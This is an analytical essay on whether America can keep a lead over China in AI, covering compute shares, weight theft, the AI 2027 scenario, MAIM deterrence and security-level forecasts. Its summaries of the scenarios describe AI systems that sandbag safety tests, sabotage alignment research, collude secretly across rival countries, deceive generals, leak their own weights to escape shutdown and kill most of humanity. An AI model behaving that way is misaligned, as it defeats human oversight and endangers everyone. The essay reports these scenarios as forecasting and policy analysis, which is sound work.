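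On these estimates, the ratio between the leading American company and China's whole AGI effort hardly changes, going from 5 to 3 in 2024 to about 2 to 1 in 2027. OpenAI's share grows because it buys chips faster than everyone else, while China's grows mostly because it takes chips away from other uses, such as the recommendation systems of its internet companies. If Chinese companies refused to pool their chips, or took three years to do so, DeepCent would be much further behind, regardless of what it stole. Dean calls the forecast informed but uncertain, because companies publish little about how many chips they have.

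Even within the story, DeepCent may have less than 10% of the world's compute. According to a footnote, 60% of China's compute is at the main site in August, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less important work. Together, that is three quarters of China's 10% share, or 7.5% of the world's compute, which would make OpenBrain's advantage closer to three to one.

If chips preserve America's lead, China has a reason to attack the chip supply. By August 2027, some Chinese officials in the story want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, but they don't prevail before the branching point. If TSMC were lost, America would keep the chips it already has, and in a takeoff this fast the loss would have little time to matter. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. If that growth stopped in August, America would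 have about a quarter less compute in December than it would otherwise have had. An attack in 2025 or 2026 would have hurt far more, and one reader asked the project why it had not written that scenario.

### The argument of "Why America Wins"

Many readers thought *AI 2027* underestimated China. In the blog post "Why America Wins", the AI Futures Project replied that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". TSMC makes the best chips and depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 America had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027, even if smuggling continued and China's own production grew.

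AI 2027 does not treat export controls as very damaging to China. It estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, much less than the threefold increase Aschenbrenner assumed. Chinese companies were also reportedly spending only a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025.

AI 2027 gives America five times China's compute but a lead of only months, because it holds that a single project's compute matters more than a country's. Google had more than any other American company, about 15% of the world total, but didn't use all of it for AI. OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the forecast, China pools two thirds of its chips and gets a project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. AI 2027 considers this generous to China, since the forecast assumes that Washington enforces its export controls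 badly, that China centralizes almost completely within about a year, and that America hardly centralizes at all. But the forecast didn't allow for Washington loosening the controls, as it began to do in December 2025.

Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, but the post gives several reasons why China won't get far ahead in them. One is that algorithmic secrets leak, because companies hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and study each other's models. The post gives this as the reason all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. If a Chinese lab found a much better method, American labs would soon have it too.

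Leaks also help whichever country is behind, so they limit America's lead as much as they limit China's chances of overtaking it. Aschenbrenner hoped to stop them and gain a year or two. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security but thinks very strict security would slow research, because many researchers would quit if the government moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

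AI 2027 also doubts that Chinese talent could make up for the missing chips. It is unsure whether China has an advantage in talent, since America recruits from the whole world, but supposes for the sake of argument that China has two to four times as much. It says this advantage "barely even registers" next to its model of takeoff, in which a lab gets a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, but progress speeds up only 25-fold because there isn't enough compute to test all their ideas.

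A talent advantage might matter against a compute gap of only two to one. The 25-fold gain comes from a thousandfold increase in researchers, or about ten doublings. If each doubling helped equally, it would speed up progress by 38%, and a country with four times the talent would move about 1.9 times as fast. That would offset a good part of OpenBrain's advantage in chips. The estimate is crude, and it may be too high because some of the 25-fold gain comes from the researchers' quality rather than their number. A stronger reason to discount talent is that by late 2027 in the story, AIs do all the research on both sides, so neither country's human researchers can compensate for a lack of chips as DeepSeek's once did. AI 2027's point about talent is therefore fairly convincing for the last months of the race and less so for the years before.

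The argument depends on takeoff coming soon. The post predicts that Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, partly because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, has built the machines that print the most advanced chips. But it says China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if Washington strictly enforced its export controls. China also builds power plants faster, which would help it more in a longer race. The AI Futures Project says China would be "in a strong position" if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s.

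The project has since moved its forecast in that direction. Its December 2025 revision puts takeoff later, around when the authors expect China's chip shortage to ease. The case for an American lead in 2027 may still hold, but on the newer dates it no longer shows that America would be ahead at takeoff, when the lead matters most.

### Two months at the branching point

OpenBrain finishes Agent-4 in September 2027. It is better at AI research than any human and speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold. It also seems to be sabotaging research that might reveal its real goals. When OpenBrain's staff add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as though they had been holding back. Tools that read the model's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover even during unrelated work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go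 back to Agent-3, and use it to design a model they can understand.

The company's leaders are interested but worry that a pause could let DeepCent take the lead. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the government sets up a committee of company leaders and officials to oversee OpenBrain. Those against shelving Agent-4 tell the committee that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. America could pause and stay ahead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and they consider both unlikely.

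The slowdown ending suggests that OpenBrain needed a lead of about three months. In that ending, it gives up Agent-4 in the autumn and has a safe model about as good as October's Agent-4 by January 2028. A two-month lead is too short for that, but the six-month lead of 2026 would have been enough. Within the story, the theft may therefore have deprived America of the chance to fix its AI and stay ahead the whole time. But if the repair took the six months that Aschenbrenner had in mind instead of three, it would use up a six-month lead as well.

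The committee's choice is also less stark than it looks. That same month, China joins other countries in publicly demanding a pause, and it had already approached American diplomats about arms control in August. The two-month lead is a strong argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a joint pause. America would still need a way to check that China had stopped. The committee also has a motive besides fear of China. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project notes that the company's leaders and the senior defense officials making the decision would lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

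### What happens to the lead in each ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, after quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers what the AI Futures Project calls "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop "when we are winning."

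OpenBrain keeps going in October because its lead is too short to stop, and in November because its lead is growing. If both arguments hold, no length of lead would make OpenBrain pause. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who both expect a longer lead to make the leader more careful.

America keeps its lead to the end, but Americans don't benefit from it. By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 is far more capable than DeepCent's best model, and neither AI shares its country's goals. The two AIs secretly make a deal. Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell their own side the same about America, so both governments hand more control to their AIs. In 2029 the countries agree to replace both models with a jointly designed successor. It serves the interests of the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

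In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead on purpose. Its researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. Safer-1 makes research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

America regains the lead with chips. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 its newest model has a research multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also help America regain the lead by slowing DeepCent's progress, by 25% at first and later by 40%.

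A fivefold advantage in compute has produced only a small lead after about three months. In August, OpenBrain had only twice DeepCent's compute but two and a half times its multiplier, because OpenBrain's models were better. The multipliers understate OpenBrain's advantage on both dates, since each compares a lab with what the same lab could do without AI. In AI 2027, a theft can wipe out months of progress in a day, while extra chips take months to rebuild a lead. America can give up its lead in this ending because it still has 50% of the world's compute to put into one project. It also needs the heads of the rival companies to agree, which they do in exchange for a place in the merged project. Without their cooperation, the AI Futures Project expects a "huge political and legal nightmare".

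DeepCent suspects that its model has the same hidden problem as Agent-4, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks a quick safety method, which doesn't work. In July 2028 its next model secretly betrays China in a deal with the American AI. The American AI gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger. Even here, OpenBrain remains under pressure. In April of that year, no one is certain that the superintelligence it has already built is safe, and some people beg for more time. The company moves on to still more capable designs because DeepCent is close behind.

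"Why America Wins" says its authors would be happiest if the two countries stopped racing. The 2026 article *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes their preferred course, a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, America and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of safety work.

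### Figures that do not agree

The project is inconsistent about the length of the lead. According to "Why America Wins", China in the scenario "lags the US by 3-6 months through 2028". In the story, the lead is two months when OpenBrain has to decide about Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending it disappears in December 2027. The blog post may be rounding, but the difference matters for the plot because the repair takes about three months. A three-month lead would have been just about enough for OpenBrain to finish it, and a six-month lead more than enough.

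China's share of world compute also varies, from 15% in the blog post to about 12% in Dean's supplement and in the story's account of mid-2026, and 10% in the story by August 2027. In the post, China is assumed to pool two thirds of its chips, and in the story nearly all of them, so DeepCent has about 10% of the world total in both. Combining the lowest share with the least pooling would give DeepCent less than 7%.

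AI 2027 also gives very different sizes for models built only a few months apart. The stolen copy of Agent-2 is about 3 terabytes, while Agent-3, which OpenBrain builds a month later, is about 10 terabytes at full precision. Storing a model's numbers less precisely shrinks its file, which might explain the difference, but the scenario doesn't say so. A larger file takes longer to steal, and after the theft OpenBrain relies on Agent-3's size for protection. The project estimates that a similar attempt would take more than three months with most outside connections closed. If Agent-2 had been as large as Agent-3, OpenBrain would have had a better chance of stopping the first theft.

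### How close the American rivals are

*AI 2027* follows a single American leader, OpenBrain, and places its domestic competitors three to nine months behind. In July 2027, for example, they release models nearly as capable as the ones OpenBrain had in January. A month later China's DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, so the theft has put China ahead of every American company except OpenBrain. That is why those debating a pause can treat China as the only rival that matters.

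Readers objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are much closer to one another than in AI 2027. They argued that researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and no one stays far ahead for long. One author conceded that the race had turned out closer than the story assumed, but still thought it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead in a few years, because an unusually close race tends to spread out again. Another reason in the story is that the company with the best internal model can use it to speed up its own research and pull away. Neither reason supports a gap as long as nine months.

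The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores the alternative. OpenBrain starts 2027 with two American competitors only a month behind it and DeepCent more than six months behind. DeepCent steals Agent-2 as before, but this time the American companies are mainly afraid of each other. They release powerful models early to attract customers and investors, and one of those models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, killing four patients.

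Later in this version, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. The American government then shuts it down without knowing about this second theft, and by November China is ahead for the first time. But the government now has another good American model to turn to, and it moves most of OpenBrain's compute to the two competitors' merged company, whose AI looks more trustworthy.

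Close American rivals would therefore change the argument at the branching point. If OpenBrain paused on its own with an American competitor a month behind, it would probably lose its lead to that company before DeepCent caught up. OpenBrain's leaders would have even more reason to refuse to pause, but the President would have less reason to back them, because America could shelve a dangerous model and still be ahead of China.

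## The case that a lead cannot be held, or decides little

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project disagree about what keeps a country ahead, but they all assume that a lead can last long enough to matter. Two other groups of writers reject that assumption. One thinks rivals would sabotage any project about to give its owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for the owner to impose its will even on nuclear-armed states. The other thinks the best models bring little power by themselves, because power depends on how many copies a country can run and how well its companies and armed forces use them.

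### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data-labeling company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a great power would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded, and that since every great power knows this, none can safely try to dominate the others. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

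The standoff holds only if rivals can see how far a project has progressed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that they can, because training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips in enormous data centers, and security at most labs is so lax that a capable state can find out what the labs are doing.

Rivals must also be able to damage the project. The mildest method is a cyberattack that spoils a training run. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, lists harsher ones, including cutting data centers' cables, assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics. Hendrycks and Khoja add that large data centers are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and that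 a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Finally, rivals must prefer the risks of an attack to the consequences of losing. Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might let one country disarm the others. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an American promise not to try this would not reassure Russia. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a government could accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid losing its sovereignty. The same reasoning applies whichever country is ahead. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suppose that Beijing takes the lead and ask how Washington might reasonably respond.

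The present gap between the countries would not provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research without human help. That could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, as in Aschenbrenner's account of takeoff, so they want states to treat it as a red line.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will threaten each other's AI projects whatever anyone recommends, and it proposes ways to make those threats less dangerous. Governments would agree on a series of escalating responses, from covert sabotage to military strikes, so that a country could back down before a war began. They would also build data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them. Katzke and Futerman saw the danger of such attacks as a reason not to race, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use it to restrain the race.

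### Why MAIM needs spies but not thieves of every kind

Aschenbrenner sees weak security as the main threat to America's lead. Under MAIM, weak security helps keep the peace, because each side can see what the other is doing and can interfere without firing missiles. Delaney therefore concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want labs to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level.

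Even theft could be stabilizing. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, says stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the countries.

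Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want dangerous models kept away from terrorists. Threats restrain a government because it has a country to lose, but they may not restrain a small group that wants to make a lethal virus. The three therefore combine deterrence between great powers with nonproliferation, which means controlling advanced chips and securing weights against everyone else. The two aims are compatible up to a point, since a lab at SL3 on RAND's scale should be able to stop criminal gangs while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence. But once Chinese spies have copied the weights, terrorists could steal them from China, and no American security measure would prevent that.

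Successful theft also weakens the prediction that rivals will attack. Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that China could keep up by stealing American models. It would then have no overwhelming lead to fear and no reason to risk a war. But in a later review, Delaney says that China might fall behind even with the same model because it has fewer chips. Theft is therefore a safer choice for China than sabotage if a stolen copy is worth a lot, but China has more reason to attack if the copy is worth little.

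*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes using deterrence to protect American models instead. The United States would commit in advance to sanctions and diplomatic penalties against any state that stole weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Much of the spying and sabotage that MAIM relies on would count as hostile under this policy.

### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Chips and data centers are the easiest parts of an AI project to watch, but watching them may reveal little about how close the project is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that better algorithms could matter as much and leave far less to observe. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials and many American developers in January 2025. A government that missed a larger breakthrough could lose the race before it reacted,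 while a government that saw chips meant for a new national cloud service and thought they were part of a superintelligence project could start a war by accident. Arnold also notes that spying to monitor a rival is hard to tell apart from spying to catch up with it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't make MAIM work. They hope inspections will improve visibility, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular. A state would threaten to attack if its rival crossed a red line, but without inspections it couldn't tell whether the rival had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could begin with espionage and rough warnings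 and make their agreements more precise over time. If so, the danger of a mistake is greatest at the start, before inspections begin.

The red line is unclear because AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow a little with each new model. A lab could approach full automation in steps too small for any one to justify a missile strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, even if they were unsure how the United States would respond, whereas a rival may not know that a lab has automated more of its research.

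Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but drawing the line there would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Critics also dispute how long a rival would have to act. Arnold and Abecassis both worry that AI could improve itself within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this taking months to years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of about a year for takeoff supports them. A slow takeoff poses a different problem for MAIM, because a follower would have more time to catch up and less reason to attack. MAIM works best when takeoff is slow enough for a rival to notice but fast enough to give it a reason to attack.

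In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, through many small steps, and to reach some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. On this view, a rival would never face a clear deadline for an attack or a sudden, complete defeat that it had to prevent. Mazarr admits that leaders who believed otherwise might still attack.

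### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

A country could spread its chips over many sites or put some underground. Wildeford and Delaney add that it could rebuild what a rival destroyed, or move the training elsewhere. Abecassis is doubtful about cyberattacks too. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restore one if someone tampers with the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, including ones based on *AI 2027*, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped either.

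Hendrycks and Khoja respond that hardening data centers takes money and time that a country would otherwise spend on building better AI. A country that hardened them anyway would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could prepare stronger measures. But some of those measures are much more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, leaving an unstable standoff.

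Abecassis may set too high a standard by requiring that sabotage stop a project. In a race where the leader is two months ahead, an attack that delays it by three months puts it behind. The follower can also attack repeatedly. These attacks work only if the leader doesn't do equal damage in return, since two countries that each lose three months are still two months apart. But a delay might be enough for a follower that only wants to avoid being dominated to catch up or negotiate.

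The follower would need the means to reach its targets. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made RAND's main case against MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In Mazarr's later summary, they argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If a few data centers hold most of the chips capable of training the leading model, though, a much smaller attack would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but says stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to do damage.

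### The risk of war

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to an AGI race. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the attacker values victory at more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the initial cost of the attack. Suppose the attack costs 1 unit and retaliation would cost 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, victory must be worth about 12 units. If it has a 10% chance, victory must be worth 910. As long as both sides can hide enough weapons to survive an attack, waiting is safer than striking.

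In the model's AGI race, waiting is unsafe, so each side has a reason to hurry. The winner dominates in every field, which leaves the loser no credible way to retaliate afterward. If the winner loses control of its AI, everyone suffers.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer this kind of comparison by arguing that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state sabotages its rival before the rival wins. But the saboteur still has to worry about the rival's response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected China to hold back for that reason, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

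Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage another country's AI coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the attempt to gain total dominance is coercive, and that threatening to stop it is self-defense. This may be a reasonable moral position, but it wouldn't prevent a war if the two governments disagreed about which of them was defending itself. Gradual escalation would help more because it would give each government several chances to stop. Mazarr and his co-authors thought MAIM would instead produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

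Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then take effective action, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he counts Chinese action as effective only if it delays American AI by at least six months, so the first two estimates already imply a 42% chance of such a delay. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China causes the delay and the United States also backs down.

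By late 2025, both sides had refined their positions more than changed them. Delaney still thought MAIM would probably fail, but considered it likely enough to plan for. Hendrycks still supported it, and argued that it could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence. Mazarr and Mueller moved on to alternatives. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that America disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI harder to attack, and to develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals would make an American project harder to sabotage, while MAIM requires it to remain vulnerable.

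### Why matching a model may not match a country's power

The second group of skeptics says less about attacks because its members don't expect a short lead in models to be so valuable. In April 2025, Lennart Heim, who led RAND's research on compute, predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably catch up that year. He thought Americans would draw the wrong conclusion from this, because China could match the best American model and still have far less AI at work in its economy.

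Heim compares chips to factory equipment. A company with a few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units or experiment with many new designs. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a Chinese lab with fewer chips can concentrate them on training a rival model. The shortage matters more when China wants to serve many users, try many research ideas and support several leading companies at once.

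Heim gives the example of AI systems that work as "virtual employees". With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many, in fields from logistics to drug discovery. Heim also recounts how Huawei used a proxy company to get about 3 million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s. Even after that, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a republished version of Heim's article, put America's share of compute at 77% and China's at 12%.

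If China stole the best American model, it would have a model of equal quality but could run fewer copies of it. That is a strong argument that the United States would keep its lead in economic growth, but a weaker one that it would keep its lead in weapons, because a few thousand copies might be enough to find a way into an enemy's military networks. A government could give those copies priority over every commercial use.

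Heim also includes AI research among the jobs that virtual employees could do, so his position is closer to *AI 2027* than it first appears. The two differ on which use of chips matters first. In Heim's account, the advantage builds up across the whole economy over time, whereas OpenBrain in *AI 2027* gains its advantage within months, before most of the economy has changed.

### How slowly technology spreads

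Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more broadly in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI is normal in the same sense as electricity, which transformed the economy but took decades to do so. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. Early factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines and retrained the workers.

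"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. An army has similar reasons to be careful with a system that chooses targets or advises commanders. If the army needs years of testing and training before it can rely on a new model, getting the model two months early makes little difference.

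This resembles Jeffrey Ding's objection to Anthropic's 2028 scenarios. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI and calls the competition a "diffusion marathon" that countries win by putting AI to use. Brian Jackson of RAND added in July 2026 that a country that lost the sprint could still pull ahead afterward if it better withstood accidents and disruption caused by AI.

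"AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, pointed out that people had taken up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their employers to reorganize. The project's scenario also avoids much of the delay because OpenBrain uses its AIs for its own research, so takeoff can begin before hospitals, factories or armies adopt them. By the time those institutions do, the AIs are superintelligent and could help redesign factories and train their workers.

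That is a good answer for the period of takeoff, but it doesn't settle what happens afterward. A superintelligence could design a weapon in days, but its country would still have to build and test it. Software is the main exception, because a cyberweapon needs no factory. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race won't rule the world. If deterrence fails, LawAI expects danger whoever wins, as countries take desperate steps to preserve their ability to strike back. A lead of a few months might therefore provoke a crisis but be too short for the leader to win it.

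In late 2025 the two teams published a joint statement agreeing that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would *not* be normal if it arrived and people deployed it soon. Their main remaining disagreement was whether such systems would arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor did not accept the timetable in *AI 2027*, but they no longer disputed that a sufficiently capable AI could break the historical pattern.

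### Four questions that divide the positions

The disagreements reduce to four questions of fact: whether attempts to steal the leading models will succeed, how much a stolen copy would help a country with fewer chips, how long leads last, and how much a lead of some months matters.

| Position | Will theft succeed? | What is a copy worth? | How long do leads last? | What are months worth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
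| Aschenbrenner | Yes, unless labs lock down | Enough to erase the lead at the start of takeoff | A year or more with secrecy, perhaps a month or two without | Possibly a decisive advantage |
| Anthropic | Its scenarios leave out weight theft | It discusses copying through distillation, which keeps China close | 12 to 24 months with tighter controls | Time for safety work and influence over global rules |
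| *AI 2027* | Yes, once | Some months of progress, but not parity | Two to three months after the theft | The difference between pausing and racing |
| MAIM | Yes, at current security levels | It narrows the gap and may make an attack less likely | Until a rival sabotages the leader | Dominance, if takeoff has begun |
| Heim, Narayanan and Kapoor | Their argument doesn't depend on it | Little without the chips and organizations to use it | Leads in models are short | Little, unless AI breaks the historical pattern |

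The last question affects how much the others matter. A theft that gains China a few months decides nothing if a few months make no difference. But if a few months can decide who dominates the world, even a theft with a small chance of success deserves a great deal of attention.

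## How likely weight theft is, and how often it could succeed

In *AI 2027*, China steals OpenBrain's weights once, in February 2027. Dean's security supplement contains the forecast behind this theft and estimates how well OpenBrain and DeepCent protect their weights and secrets from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027. Dean defines the security levels more precisely than RAND does. A company reaches level 3 for weights, for example, when it has a 95% chance of stopping a level 3 attacker from copying its best model within two months.

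| Date | OpenBrain's weights | OpenBrain's secrets | DeepCent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | SL2 | SL1 | SL0 |
| December 2025 | SL2 | SL1 | SL1 |
| December 2026 | SL3 | SL2 | SL3 |
| April 2027 | SL3 | SL3 | SL4 |
| August 2027 | SL4 | SL3 | SL4 |
| December 2027 | SL5 | SL5 | SL5 |

Dean puts companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in 2024, assuming that about 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights in their daily research, too many for it to protect the weights from a dishonest employee. Google, an older company, might already have been at SL3. Dean sees little reason for anyone to improve in 2025, because DeepSeek was giving away the weights of models not far behind the best American ones. In 2026 OpenBrain's models begin to speed up research, which makes a six-month lead worth defending.

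After the theft, the government helps OpenBrain reach SL5. Dean estimates that a top-priority effort would need about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, but the story leaves only ten months between the theft and December 2027. The supplement's table also has OpenBrain at level 5 for protecting secrets by December 2027, while its text puts this in 2028.

### Two polls of security workshops

Dean drew on two polls. Twenty-seven people answered questions at a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one agreed that a state would "most likely" steal the weights of a leading model from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen thought no company would reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that a government spending more than $100 billion could get a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months.

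The first result is a count of the people who agreed, so it doesn't give a probability of theft. Someone who thought a theft 55% likely and someone who thought it 99% likely would both have agreed. People who go to a workshop on AI security may also worry about theft more than other specialists.

The question was also much broader than the plot. It covered theft by any state from any American company over five years, whereas in the plot, China steals the leading company's newest model by February 2027. If the chance of a theft before 2030 were 78%, the share of people who agreed, and the risk were the same every month, the chance of a theft by the end of February 2027 would be about 50%. That includes thefts by other countries and from other companies.

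The second poll, held over Zoom in January 2025, had ten participants and a 90% response rate. Respondents did give probabilities, but there were so few of them that one unusual answer could move an average by several points. *AI 2027* follows some of the answers and departs from others.

| Question | Average answer | What *AI 2027* assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals leading American weights in 2027, will the US government find out within a month? | 46.9% | Yes |
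| If the government finds out that China stole a model with strong hacking skills, will it urgently raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | It takes about 12 months |
| Will a data center the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant computing project, reach SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | Yes, around the end of 2027 |
| Will a US government project with 200 top researchers, chosen to keep spies out, still contain a spy or someone under coercion? | 51% | Yes, until August 2027 |

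The participants thought detection and SL5 were each slightly less likely than not, but Dean wrote both into the story because AI advances faster in it, and the government gets more involved, than the participants may have had in mind. That is fair in a story, but it means the security forecast holds only if the rest of *AI 2027* does. If the two events were independent, the participants' figures would give about a one in five chance of both. They are probably not independent, since a government that caught a theft would try harder to prevent the next one, so the true chance should be somewhat higher.

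Both changes make American security in *AI 2027* better than the participating specialists expected.

### The spy rate

Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the American employees who know a company's important secrets are passing them to China, either as spies or under coercion. Dean finds roughly the same share of spies, about five people, among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. The rate rises to 1% in 2026, which gives OpenBrain 20 compromised employees out of 2,000. OpenBrain then restricts access to 300 people, including three spies, by April 2027, then to 200 with one spy, and by December to 100 with none.

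One wartime project is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and the estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because a count of known spies omits any who were never identified, and because the Manhattan Project vetted its staff more strictly than AI companies have. On the other hand, its best-known spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, volunteered out of sympathy for communism, and China may find fewer such volunteers at AI companies.

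The second poll provides a check on the rate. If each employee independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, a group of 200 has a 63% chance of containing at least one spy. The participants said 51%, which implies a rate of about 0.36% per employee. The two rates are close, considering how little evidence supports either.

They also show how hard it is to remove every spy. With 100 people left, the chance that at least one is compromised is 39% at Dean's rate and 30% at the participants' rate. It is therefore more likely than not that OpenBrain has no spies on its staff in December 2027, but that is far from a safe assumption. These figures cover people who know research secrets. To help someone copy the weights, an insider would also need access to particular machines, which a company can restrict more easily.

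### RAND's 2024 study and what followed

RAND's 2024 report on model weights, the source of the five levels, is partly out of date because it predates AI models that could do much hacking themselves. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. The report lists 38 ways of gaining access to a model's weights and finds that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. The experts then helped score how feasible each was for each class of attacker.

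The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, and they agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but they disagreed about states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for state-level attackers.

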